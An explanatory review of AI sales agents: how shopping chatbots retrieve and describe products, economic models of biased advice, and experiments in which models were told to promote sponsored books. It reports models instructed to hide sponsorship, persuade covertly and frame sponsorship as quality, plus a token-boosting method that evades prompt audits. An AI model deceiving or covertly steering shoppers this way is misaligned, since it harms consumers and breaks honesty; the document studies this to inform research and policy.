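# Whether AI Sales Agents Persuade Consumers to Accept the Products They Recommend

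## AI sales agents and how acceptance of a recommendation is measured

An AI sales agent is a conversational AI system that recommends products and whose operator gains from what the user chooses. Online retailers run such systems in their shops, and makers of general chatbots have added shopping functions. An assistant instructed to promote certain products can greatly raise the share of people who choose them, and people seem to keep those products about as often as any others they choose. It is less clear whether persuasion also makes people more likely to buy. AI tools raised the number of purchases at one large retailer, but the cause could have been persuasion, usefulness or both.

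Many people already use these systems. Amazon vice president Rajiv Mehta said that more than 300 million customers used the company's assistant Rufus in 2025 (Axios, *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*, 2026). Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. It is less clear whether ChatGPT counts as a sales agent. OpenAI announced a function that asks clarifying questions, searches the web and writes a buyer's guide in *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT also carries ads, but OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* states that product results are separate from the ads and that partnerships do not influence the selection.

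### How a shopping assistant works

A shopping assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write fluent answers. Its training does not provide a shop's current stock or prices, so builders connect it to outside tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides these tools into retrieval of product data and functions for searching, filtering and ranking.

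When a shopper asks for a cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat, the model first turns the request into a catalogue query. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a merchant's assistant whose query also draws on the pages the shopper has visited, the contents of the cart and past orders. An encoder converts the query and the product descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings, and the system fetches the products closest to the query. A second model then re-sorts the 50 closest products by a relevance score learned from earlier shoppers' clicks.

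AI sales agents show shoppers only a few of the available products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an eBook through a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot's search tool returned five titles per query from a catalogue of 5,495, so a shopper who asked one question would see about one product in a thousand.

The language model then describes the items, changing or adding to the catalogue text. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may simplify product titles, summarise reviews and attach labels such as "Budget-friendly". That label might mean that reviewers often mention good value, but it does not guarantee the lowest price. Amazon says its assistant remembers details from earlier conversations, so a customer who has mentioned a dog that sheds and later asks about a robot vacuum cleaner will read that the vacuum copes well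 with pet hair.

The last step is handling objections. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this step with an invented dialogue. A shopper wants a laptop bag and turns down a matching sleeve. The assistant offers a discount on the pair, but the shopper hesitates. The assistant then mentions satisfied reviewers and a limited-time offer, and the shopper takes both items.

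### Where a commercial interest can enter

A sponsored product is one that the system's operator has a financial reason to promote. Steering is any attempt by the system to move a consumer's choice towards a particular product, through where it places the product or what it says. Steering can happen at each step of the process above.

Retrieval is the earliest stage at which an operator can favor a product. The merchant's assistant in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* has one search mode for items that match the request and another for items to cross-sell (additional products) or up-sell (more expensive ones). The second mode can help a shopper who has forgotten the vacuum bags, but it also determines which products the conversation will be about before the model writes its reply. The operator can then favor a product through the order of the results.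 Promoting a product by its position alone, with a neutral description, is placement. It works in a chat window much as it does on a search page, with the operator putting the sponsored item first in the row.

The operator has more freedom with wording, and usually controls it through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model that the user normally does not see. *LERA* (2026), a design for auctioning advertising space in chatbots, includes a prompt instruction to "naturally incorporate" the winning advertiser "without mentioning other brands". In one version of their experiment, Salvi and colleagues told the model to make sponsored books "significantly more attractive" than the rest. Such instructions take minutes to write and need no retraining, so an operator can change the sales pitch in every conversation at once.

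*AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) alters the probabilities from which the model draws its next word or word fragment, rather than the model's instructions. If the model would produce fragment *v* with probability P(*v*), the method makes the new probability proportional to P(*v*) × e^*b* for fragments that continue an advertiser's keyword and leaves the weight of all others unchanged. With *b* = 2, a single fragment that had a 5% chance gets about 28%. The boost begins only after the model has started such a keyword by itself, and it fades as the keyword nears completion, which keeps the sentence fluent. An auditor could not detect this kind of promotion by reading the system prompt.

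Training is the least visible route. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026), Zhang, Mao and colleagues, from Renmin University and the Chinese retailer JD.com, trained a shopping agent on real sessions that had ended in a purchase. The higher the agent ranked the purchased item, the larger the reward. They treat a purchase as a sign that the agent met the shopper's need, which is often true, but the reward is the same whether the sale followed good advice or pressure. This stage of training also leaves out shoppers who sensibly bought nothing, although a second stage learns from shoppers' complaints and corrections, including those in sessions without a sale. Rewards can also encourage accuracy. The training scheme in *RealWorldShop* (2026) gives credit for answers based on catalogue data and deducts points for unsupported product claims.

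Werner and colleagues point out that a model whose training data over-represent some brands may favour them even if nobody intended it to.

### The search page and the salesperson

Search pages show ads separately from other results. Google announced in October 2025 that it would group text ads under one "Sponsored results" label that stays visible as people scroll, and let users collapse the group with a click. Many people still fail to recognise search ads, but those who do can skip them and read the other results. Lin and colleagues observe that a chatbot's answer has no fixed slot for sponsored content. If the operator lets the model include a promotion within its advice, users have no separate ad to skip.

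An operator can also keep ads separate from the model's answer. In the scheme described in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the model writes its complete answer without ads, and a separate mechanism then inserts ready-made ads between sentences, leaving the answer's text and order unchanged. Search pages, meanwhile, are becoming more like chats. Shoppers had to click an icon to open Amazon's Rufus, but its successor answers some queries in the ordinary search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

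Werner and colleagues consider the human salesperson the closest precedent for an AI sales agent, since both can ask what the customer wants, adapt the argument and respond to a refusal. A ranked list or a banner cannot do any of this within a single visit. Werner and colleagues stress that one AI system, unlike a salesperson, can hold millions of tailored conversations at the same time. Customers probably also have different expectations of the two. A customer in a shop usually knows who pays the salesperson, but someone who uses the same chatbot for a tax form and for a vacuum cleaner has less reason to think of it as a seller.

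### Information, persuasion and manipulation

Three sentences about the vacuum cleaner mark out the terms.

- Information: "This model weighs 2.6 kilograms and runs for 40 minutes on one charge."
- Persuasion: "With a dog that sheds as much as yours, you will be glad of the stronger brush, so I would take this one."
- Manipulation: "Only two are left at this price", when the warehouse holds hundreds.

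Persuasion means changing someone's choice by what is said, whether or not it is accurate or helpful. It overlaps with informing, because the battery figure alone may decide the choice for a shopper with a large flat. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, also treats manipulation as one part of persuasion. It contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons and succeeds only if these hold up to the listener's scrutiny. Placement changes how the options are arranged without making an argument, so it is closer to what the study calls nudging than to either manipulation or rational persuasion.

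What counts as manipulation is open to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that many researchers doubt whether influence must be hidden to count, since a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into a donation does so openly. The rival criterion, that manipulation bypasses reason, is also problematic because people often accept a trustworthy person's word without conscious reasoning and without being manipulated. In shopping, the hard cases are true statements selected to favor one product. An assistant can list every strength of the sponsored vacuum cleaner and one weakness of each rival without saying anything false.

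Akbulut and colleagues also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. The shopper who hurries because of the invented shortage has suffered process harm even if the vacuum cleaner turns out to be excellent. A count of changed choices therefore cannot show manipulation by itself. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of both honest and manipulative arguments, and they count manipulative cues in the model's messages separately.

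### What studies count

| Measure | What researchers count | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of people who choose a sponsored or promoted product | Whether anyone bought more than before |
| Keep rate | The share who keep the chosen product when offered money instead | Whether they would have paid the shop's price |
| Conversion rate | The share of visitors who buy something | Which product they bought, and how well it suits them |
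| Spending | Money per visitor, or per order (cart value) | Whether extra money went on more goods or dearer ones |
| Returns and ratings | Goods that buyers send back, and the marks they give | Whether a better product was available |
| Detection of steering | The share who notice that the system favoured a product, or can name it | Whether noticing changed their choice |

An assistant can raise a product's selection rate among buyers without raising the conversion rate, because the first measures which product buyers choose and the second measures what share of visitors buy. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 visitors to a shop buy a vacuum cleaner, and 20 of them choose the sponsored model. If an assistant moves 30 of the other buyers to that model, its selection rate rises from 20% to 50%. The sponsor gains 30 sales and its competitors lose 30, but the shop still sells 100 vacuum cleaners, so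 the conversion rate stays at 10%.

Everyone in the eBook experiment had to pick a book, so it could measure only whether persuasion changed which book they chose. Salvi and colleagues therefore also tested how much participants valued their pick by offering them one dollar in its place. Persuasion steeply increased the share of people who selected a promoted book, but the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar showed no reliable difference. This suggests that people liked the promoted books about as much as the ones they would otherwise have chosen, and gives no sign that persuasion made them want a book more.

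In a series of trials at a cross-border online retailer, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, found that AI tools raised conversion rates, the share of visitors who placed an order, but barely changed cart values. Returns and ratings did not get worse, which counts against the idea that the tools persuaded people to make purchases they regretted. This is limited evidence about the quality of the advice, however, because returning goods takes effort and buyers who never learned of a better product have no reason to complain about the one they bought.

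Researchers define detection in different ways. Werner and colleagues asked participants whether the assistant had tried to influence their choice, and 39% had not noticed. Salvi and colleagues asked people who reported a bias to also name the favoured products, scored the share of correct names, and gave a zero to everyone who had noticed nothing. The second test is much harder to pass, so low scores on it do not contradict a higher rate of noticing on the first.

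### Points, percentages and baselines

In the eBook experiment, the selection rate was 22.4% with the search page and 61.2% with the persuading chatbot. The chatbot's rate was 38.8 percentage points higher, or 173% higher in relative terms. The gap between these two measures is wider when the starting rate is low. If 5% of visitors buy something, a relative increase of 22% raises the rate to 6.1%, which is about one more buyer per hundred visitors. Shops and advertisers tend to report relative changes.

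The size of a change also depends on the baseline. In the eBook experiment, one product in five was sponsored, so people who picked at random would have chosen a sponsored book 20% of the time, and the search page's 22.4% is close to chance. The largest sales gain that Fang and colleagues report, 16.3%, came from a chatbot that answered questions before purchase, while customers in the comparison group had no live help. The gain might have been far smaller if the comparison had been with a competent human agent. Akbulut and colleagues used a stricter comparison. Their control group read information cards that already favoured one option, so any further shift in the chat groups comes from the conversation and not from one-sided material as such.

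The true effect may be above zero even when a study finds no significant difference. A chatbot that only put sponsored books first had a selection rate of 26.8%, 4.4 percentage points above the search page. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, ran from −3.9 to 12.7 points. Placement in a chat may therefore add nothing or a fair amount, and 400 people per group were too few to tell which.

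Random assignment matters most. Amazon reports that shoppers who use its assistant are "over 60% more likely" to buy something on the same visit. This compares people who opened the assistant with people who did not, and Amazon mentions no random assignment. Someone who asks whether a blender crushes ice is probably already close to buying one. The assistant may have helped, but the figure would be similar if it had only attracted the shoppers most likely to buy. When researchers randomly assign access to the assistant, both groups include similar proportions of shoppers who were already likely to buy, so a difference in purchases larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant.

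## Economic and psychological theory of advice from a paid seller

Economists and psychologists modeled biased advice long before shops used chatbots. Most of these models concern brokers, car dealers or lobbyists, but an AI sales agent puts a shopper in the same position. The adviser knows more about the product, the shopper makes the decision, and someone earns money if the shopper chooses a particular option. The effect of the advice depends largely on how well the shopper understands this incentive.

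Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to influence behaviour: change people's incentives, make an action easier, or give them information. Only the third counts as persuasion in Kamenica's terms. An AI sales agent can use all three. For example, it can offer a discount as an incentive, or make buying easier by finding the product and filling the cart. The theories below deal mainly with what the adviser says, so an agent could raise sales for reasons they do not cover.

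### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it. A vacuum cleaner seller's claim that "you will be glad of the stronger brush" is close to cheap talk, but a claim about the machine's weight is not, because anyone can check it on a scale.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose choice affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by behaving differently, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' interests are more similar.

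Suppose, for example, that vacuum cleaners come in strengths from 0 to 100 and every need on that scale is equally common. The seller always prefers to sell a machine 10 points stronger than the buyer needs, because stronger machines cost more. If buyers believed the seller's exact figure for the strength they need, the seller would add 10 to it. Buyers would learn to subtract 10, the seller would then add 20, and soon buyers would learn nothing from the figures.

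The seller can still credibly give rougher advice, recommending "basic" to buyers who need less than 30 and "strong" to all others. Buyers then choose the middle of the recommended range, 15 or 65. When a buyer needs exactly 30, the seller would like to sell a 40, which is 25 points away from both. "Basic" is closer to what the seller wants for any lower need, and "strong" is closer for any higher need, so the seller has no reason to lie. If the seller's bias were only 2 points, the seller could credibly distinguish up to five ranges of need. With a bias of 25 points or more, buyers would learn nothing from the recommendation.

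Rational buyers therefore still listen to a biased adviser, but they discount the advice. To do so, they must know roughly how large the bias is. A shopper who doesn't know that the assistant's operator earns more on strong machines will take a recommendation to buy one at face value.

### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender the extra power to fix in advance a rule for what the receiver will learn. The sender cannot distort the result afterwards. The receiver knows the rule and updates beliefs by the laws of probability, which is what "Bayesian" means here. The main example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to convince a judge, but the same numbers can be applied to a shop.

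Suppose a product suits 30 of every 100 buyers. No buyer knows whether it suits them, and each buys only if at least 50% confident that it does. Without advice their confidence is 30%, so nobody buys. A seller who recommends the product only to those it suits makes 30 sales. The seller can sell more by also recommending it to 30 of the other 70. The product then suits 30 of the 60 buyers who hear a recommendation, so their confidence is 50%, which is just enough for all 60 to buy.

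| Who hears a recommendation | Recommendations per 100 buyers | True chance that the product fits | Sales if buyers know the rule | Sales if buyers suspect no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only buyers it suits | 30 | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| Those, and 3 in 7 of the rest | 60 | 50% | 60 | 60 |
| Those, and 4 in 7 of the rest | 70 | 43% | 0 | 70 |
| Everyone | 100 | 30% | 0 | 100 |

If the product suits a share *p* of buyers, and buyers require confidence *c* that it suits them, the seller can persuade at most *p* ÷ *c* of all buyers, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. More demanding buyers get better advice. If they required 75% confidence, the seller could recommend the product to only 40 out of 100 buyers, and it would suit 30 of those 40.

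In the last column, buyers do not suspect bias and treat every recommendation as honest. The seller therefore has no reason to stop at 60 and can sell to all 100, 70 of whom get a product that does not suit them.

Even buyers who know the rule gain nothing from it on average. Half of the 60 purchases are mistakes, and if a mistake loses a buyer as much as a good purchase gains, the buyers are no better off than if they had bought nothing. Following the advice is still reasonable, since refusing it would not leave them better off either. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is wrong for them. This honesty makes the salesman more credible to the remaining customers, ideally just enough for them to buy. Since those customers are indifferent between buying and not buying, even a little independent information is worth having, and reading one outside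 review could make the recommendation useful to them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication would give the seller a larger gain from rational buyers, so 60% is the maximum. Unlike in the cheap-talk model, the seller can reveal less information when its interests are closer to the buyer's, because it needs less evidence to persuade the buyer.

An AI sales agent fits the assumption of a fixed rule unusually well in one respect, because its system prompt applies the same rule in every conversation, more consistently than a human sales team could. It fits badly in another, because shoppers normally cannot read the prompt and have to guess the rule. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) studies Bayesian persuasion in dialogue without an advance commitment. In one of its set-ups, the prompt describes the receiving language model as an expert in Bayesian persuasion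 and instructs it to calculate the value of accepting. Ordinary shoppers have no such coaching, so results from a set-up like this would apply more to wary buyers than to trusting ones.

### Commissions and unsuitable sales

Suppose a salesperson knows that the more expensive of two vacuum cleaners is wrong for a customer. Selling it anyway earns an extra $5 in commission. One such sale in ten leads to a complaint, which costs the salesperson $30. The expected cost is 10% × $30 = $3, so the unsuitable sale earns $2 more on average than the honest one. The honest sale would earn more only if more than one in six unsuitable sales led to a complaint, or if each complaint cost more than $50.

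Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *How (not) to pay for advice*, analysed an adviser who is unsure which of two products fits. Let *t* be the commission on the premium product, *m* the adviser's expected cost when a customer ends up with the wrong product, and *q* the chance that the premium product is the better fit. Recommending the premium product brings the adviser *t* − (1 − *q*)*m*, and recommending the basic one brings −*qm*. The premium product is the more profitable recommendation when

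*q* > 1/2 − *t*/(2*m*).

Without a commission, the threshold is 50%, and the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to fit. With a commission of $5 and a mismatch cost of $10, the threshold falls to 25%, so the adviser recommends the premium product to some customers it probably does not suit. If the expected mismatch cost is $3, as in the first example, the commission exceeds it, so the adviser recommends the premium product to everyone and the advice carries no information.

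Whether firms pay such commissions depends on their customers. Inderst and Ottaviani distinguish wary customers, who can infer a hidden commission from a high price, from naive ones, who believe that the advice is unbiased. In their basic model, firms that face only wary customers pay no commission and charge openly for advice, because these customers will pay for advice they can trust. Firms that face naive customers give advice for free, charge a high price for the product and pay a high commission. Naive customers expect to break even but lose money on average.

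A free AI sales agent resembles the second arrangement, although a shop could also offer free advice because well-advised customers come back. Naivety about advisers seems common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of financial products in Europe, in which more than half thought advisers or the provider's own staff gave completely independent advice.

Wary customers can protect naive ones. In the shop with 100 buyers, a seller who must treat everyone alike can either follow the 3-in-7 rule and sell to 60, or recommend the product to everyone and sell only to the naive. The second policy earns more once over 60% of buyers are naive. Inderst and Ottaviani's model has a similar threshold. The protection disappears if the seller can tell the two groups apart. A conversation might make that easy, since a shopper who asks who pays for the recommendations reveals some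 wariness.

Commissions can also improve advice. An adviser who expects to recommend the basic product anyway has little reason to find out whether the premium one would suit the customer better. If the premium product suits 30% of customers and a mismatch costs the adviser $10, the adviser has the most reason to learn about the customer when the commission on the premium product is $4, and none when it is $10. Inderst and Ottaviani therefore warn that banning commissions can leave even wary customers with worse advice. Their *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012) extends the warning to disclosure rules when several producers compete to pay the adviser. An AI sales agent needs largely computing time and product data to learn what suits a customer, and an operator with nothing to gain from a sale may spend less on both.

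### Penalties, reputation and competition

The $5 commission no longer makes a bad recommendation profitable if the seller also risks losing future business. Suppose a customer would bring in another $40 of profit over the coming years, and a bad recommendation makes the customer 10 percentage points more likely to leave. That raises the expected cost by $4, from $3 to $7. The risk deters the seller only if the customer eventually finds out that the advice was bad. A customer will discover within a week that a blender cannot crush ice, but may never notice that it was slightly overpriced.

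Penalties for unsuitable sales, when imposed, can be very large. After a 1994 review of private pension sales in the United Kingdom, financial institutions reportedly paid customers £12 billion in compensation. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) mention this case in *Misselling through Agents* and explain why firms allow unsuitable sales. A firm pays the same staff to find customers and to advise them, and rewarding staff for finding customers also tempts them to sell to those customers whether or not the product is suitable. Enforcing good advice costs money, so the firm tolerates some sales that lose money after penalties. In their model, advice improves when penalties rise or when the firm gets better at detecting unsuitable sales.

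An AI sales agent earns no commission, so an operator can probably enforce good advice more cheaply than a firm with a human sales force, but it can also enforce bad advice more cheaply. Training the model on sales could also bring back the incentive to give bad advice, because it rewards the model much as a commission rewards a salesperson.

A subscription gives customers more power over an adviser than a one-off fee does, because they can cancel it. In a conference discussion of *How (not) to pay for advice*, Bar-Isaac (2009) pointed out that customers cannot use the fee to influence the adviser, because they have already paid it when the advice comes. In *Online Advertisements with LLMs*, Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) similarly proposed giving users' satisfaction some influence over which ads a chatbot selects. The chatbot would predict how satisfied the user will be with each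 answer altered to include an ad, and weigh that along with the advertiser's bid and the chance of a click. This would penalise promotions that annoy people, but it might miss a misleading answer that users happen to like.

Competition has mixed effects. In *How (not) to pay for advice*, it benefits consumers because firms have to offer them more, which limits how much firms can exploit naive ones. But firms still have little incentive to tell customers about the conflict of interest, since naive customers are more profitable. In *Misselling through Agents*, rivals can make customers harder to find, so the firm has to reward sales more strongly, which lowers the quality of advice.

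### When a chatbot platform gains from distorted answers

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, modelled a chatbot company that has a monopoly and earns money from both subscriptions and advertising. For each plan it chooses an answer quality *q*, an advertising load *a* between 0 and 1, and a price. Advertising removes a fraction δ*a* of the quality. Slanted recommendations are one reason for the loss, and others are lower trust and users who withhold personal details. A little more advertising on a plan raises profit when

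λ*q* + *r*(1 − *a*) > (2θ − 1)*q*δ.

The left side is the additional advertising revenue. λ measures how much good answers add to the value of an ad, perhaps because the system better understands what the user wants, and *r* measures what ads earn regardless of quality. The right side is the net loss of subscription revenue. θ measures how much a user values quality, and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across users.

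For the lower half of users, the right side is zero or negative, so the company shows them as much advertising as possible. These users would not pay much for better answers. Making their plan worse also discourages users who value better answers more from switching to it, which lets the company charge those users more.

One of the paper's illustrations sets λ = 0.2, *r* = 0.15 and δ = 0.6, which are not values from a real platform. The quarter of users who value quality least get ads and no useful service. Users between the 25th and about the 67th percentile get useful answers with the maximum advertising, those up to about the 85th get fewer ads, and the rest get no ads. Compared with a company that sells only subscriptions, users between the 25th and 67th percentiles are better off and everyone above them is worse off, including the ad-free subscribers, who pay more for the same service.

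A user at θ = 0.9 would get quality 0.8 without ads. The first small amount of advertising would bring in ad revenue at a rate of 0.31 but reduce subscription revenue at a rate of 0.38, so the company shows this user no ads. This assumes that users notice the full loss of quality. If they noticed only half of it, δ would in effect be 0.3, the loss would be only 0.19, and advertising would be profitable even on the best plan. A platform therefore has the strongest incentive to distort answers in ways that users do not detect.

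Less advertising can leave users worse off in this model, because advertising also pays for quality. With another set of values, the total benefit to users was 0.032 without a limit on advertising, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum. The model also assumes a monopoly. If users could easily switch to a rival with undistorted answers, distortion would probably cost the company more.

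### Informative and persuasive advertising

Economists have long disagreed about what advertising does. On the informative view, people learn from ads that a product exists, what it costs and what it can do, so buyers find better matches and sellers have to compete harder on price. On the persuasive view, ads change what people want. They make buyers loyal to a brand and less sensitive to its price, even if the product suits them no better than before.

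Both views can explain the same sales figures. When the persuading chatbot in the eBook experiment raised the selection rate of sponsored books, it may have told people about books they would enjoy, or it may have made ordinary books sound more attractive. A better test is whether the recommendation mainly sways people the product suits, as it should if the assistant informs them, or sways everyone about equally, as it should if the assistant only persuades.

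Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, accept that commercial influence can help people who have little time and too many options. They define the size of that influence as how much a commercial intervention in the answer changes the probability that a given product is recommended or chosen. This measure does not show whether the user benefited, and Qiu and Mei regard distinguishing helpful influence from conflicted influence as the central problem.

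### The persuasion knowledge model

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, which holds that people learn over time how others try to influence them and how they can respond. A remark's meaning changes once someone recognises it as a sales tactic. "That jacket looks great on you" is pleasant from a friend but suspicious from a shop assistant on commission. The usual prediction is that people resist a tactic they recognise, although the model also allows them to judge it fair and buy anyway.

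In the economic models, wary customers always discount biased advice, but in the persuasion knowledge model, people need something to alert them first. A shop assistant provides many cues, such as a uniform, a till and sometimes excessive enthusiasm, while a general chatbot provides few. Qiu and Mei argue that users cannot discount influence they do not perceive. A brand named in an answer can make users suspicious, but if the system instead changes which features it emphasises or which products it compares, they may see no sign of advertising.

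*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which 65% called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. Many worried that hidden ads would influence them without their noticing. The sample is tiny, but the worry makes sense because shoppers can distrust a chatbot in general without knowing which sentence to doubt.

### Predictions that experiments can test

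- **Disclosure of payment.** If shoppers are naive, telling them that someone pays for the recommendation should lower the selection rate of sponsored products. If they are already wary, it should change little. A null result, such as the finding that a disclosed bank interest did not weaken a chatbot's influence, is therefore ambiguous. Researchers can resolve the ambiguity by adding a group whose adviser credibly has no stake. Wary people should follow that adviser more readily.

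- **Dominated options.** A dominated option pays less than an available alternative whatever happens. Rational buyers who can see the payoffs should never accept one, however good the sales talk. If many people do, neither cheap talk nor Bayesian persuasion can fully explain the agent's influence.

- **Recognition.** The persuasion knowledge model predicts that steering works less well on people who recognise it. The best test is a randomly assigned warning, since people who notice steering unprompted may be more sceptical to begin with.

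- **Checking.** Easy access to independent information should reduce the number of unsuitable purchases, and it should matter most for people who are barely convinced.

- **Type of product and seller.** Operators have more to gain from bad advice when buyers cannot judge quality even after the purchase, or are unlikely to return. Steering should be more common there than in shops that depend on regular customers.

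- **Free and paid plans.** If the platform model is right, distortion should be greater on free or cheap plans than on expensive ones. The difference should shrink for kinds of distortion that subscribers cannot detect.

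## Shopping experiments with assistants told to promote certain products

Researchers can test steering directly by telling a shopping assistant to favour certain products and recording what people choose. Salvi and colleagues did this with eBooks in early 2026, and Werner and colleagues did it two years earlier with a choice between two novels. *The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) used clothes people bought on Amazon. All three teams randomly assigned people to their assistants.

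### The eBook experiment

Salvi and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid studies, to recruit 2,012 people in the United States who read eBooks at least one or two days a week. Each participant was paid $2 and chose one book, which they expected to receive after the study. They chose from 5,495 Kindle titles, which came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s and cost $7.40 on average.

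For each request, the chatbot's search tool randomly marked one of its five results as sponsored, and the search page marked two of every ten. Because the choice was random, sponsored books matched people's requests about as well as the others did, so any clear preference for them had to come from the promotion. Steering probably did readers little harm, since the other books were similarly relevant. An advertiser pushing a poor match could do more harm, though it might also persuade fewer people. Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser who matched products to people's tastes would persuade more people.

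There were five conditions:

- **Search page.** Sponsored books came first in the results, without a label.
- **Chat placement.** A chatbot showed five books in a row, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the model wrote the descriptions. Its system prompt told it to push sponsored books strongly and never to reveal that they were sponsored.
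- **Persuasion with label and warning.** The researchers told participants beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Covert persuasion.** The prompt told the model to persuade without raising suspicion and to describe all books at similar length.

Each person in a chat condition talked to one of five models, again chosen at random. Three were American (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5) and two were Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

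| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Kept their book | Kept it after debriefing | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 11.7% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 39.9% |
| Covert persuasion | 40.7% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 14.6% |

### How many choices changed

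Out of 1,000 people, 224 would choose a sponsored book using the search page, and 612 would choose one using the persuading chatbot. The difference is 388 people, so at least half of the 776 who would otherwise have chosen another book switched. The share is higher if the sales talk also put some people off sponsored books. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 43% for the labelled version and 24% for the covert one.

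Nearly all of this effect came from the chatbot's persuasive wording. The placement chat also listed sponsored books first, but their selection rate was 34.4 percentage points lower than in the persuasion chat. The search page's rate was close to chance, so that condition is almost a comparison with no promotion. Position may matter more in real shops, where a page can list many near-identical products. If so, the gap between a persuading chatbot and paid search results would be smaller there.

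The experiment had no chatbot that was free to recommend the book it judged best. Such a chatbot might also have persuaded 60% of people to follow its advice. The results therefore show that an operator can use a chatbot's recommendations to steer people toward a product chosen at random, but not whether a paid recommendation is more persuasive than an honest one.

The persuading chatbot's selection rate ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5. Only about 80 people used each model in each condition, so each figure could be off by about 11 points, and no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues conclude that leading models as a class can persuade. All five models clearly persuaded people when told to push openly, but the groups were too small to show that the models were equally persuasive.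 Under the covert instructions, DeepSeek's rate was 28.7%, which is compatible with no effect.

In the two conditions that hid the sponsorship, the models' system prompt also included a statement that participants had consented to being deceived. Models might be less willing to mislead customers who had not consented.

### The label and the warning

In line with the persuasion knowledge model, Salvi and colleagues predicted before the experiment that the label and warning would lower the selection rate. The rate fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but this 5.7-point drop was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, corrected for the ten comparisons between conditions, ran from a 15.2-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

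Disclosing payment may still have an effect. The researchers chose groups of about 400 to detect differences of about 10 points, so they would probably have missed a true effect of 6. Without the correction for multiple comparisons, the interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, which weakly suggests a modest reduction. The evidence is stronger that the label and warning did not remove most of the persuasive effect, since even a fall of 15.2 points would remove only about two fifths of the 38.8-point gap between the persuading chatbot and the search page.

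Timing also weakens the comparison, because people used the unlabelled chatbot between 19 and 26 January 2026 and the labelled one between 9 and 11 February. Random assignment within each period can't rule out differences between the two periods. If news about advertising in chatbots had made the February group warier, for example, some of the 5.7 points would not be due to the label. If that group was less wary, the label's effect was larger than 5.7 points. The covert chatbot also ran in February, but its selection rate was 20.5 points below that of the open version, and timing is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

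In the labelled condition, models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality or relevance, which could also weaken the label's effect. Search ads don't have this problem, because search pages don't add a favourable explanation of the label.

### What the books were worth to the people who chose them

Depending on the condition, between 30.3% and 38.8% of participants kept their book when offered one dollar for it, and no difference between conditions was statistically significant. The keep rate was 4.6 points higher with the persuading chatbot than with the search page (interval −4.7 to 13.8 points). Salvi and colleagues had expected the chat conditions to raise the keep rate. They interpreted the result as a sign that the chatbot had really convinced people, reasoning that those who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money.

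That reading is plausible, but the test is weak. Persuasion changed the choices of about 39 people in every 100, while the keep rate is an average over all 100. If those 39 had been 12 percentage points less likely to keep their new choice than their original one, the overall rate would have fallen by about 4.7 points, which is barely inside the interval. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large loss of value among the people who switched, but a small loss could have gone undetected.

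The low keep rates also suggest that few people cared much about their choice. The average book cost $7.40, yet about two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book. In a pilot that offered two dollars, almost everyone took the money. Shoppers who barely care which novel they get are easy to persuade, but they may be much harder to persuade when choosing between two $300 vacuum cleaners.

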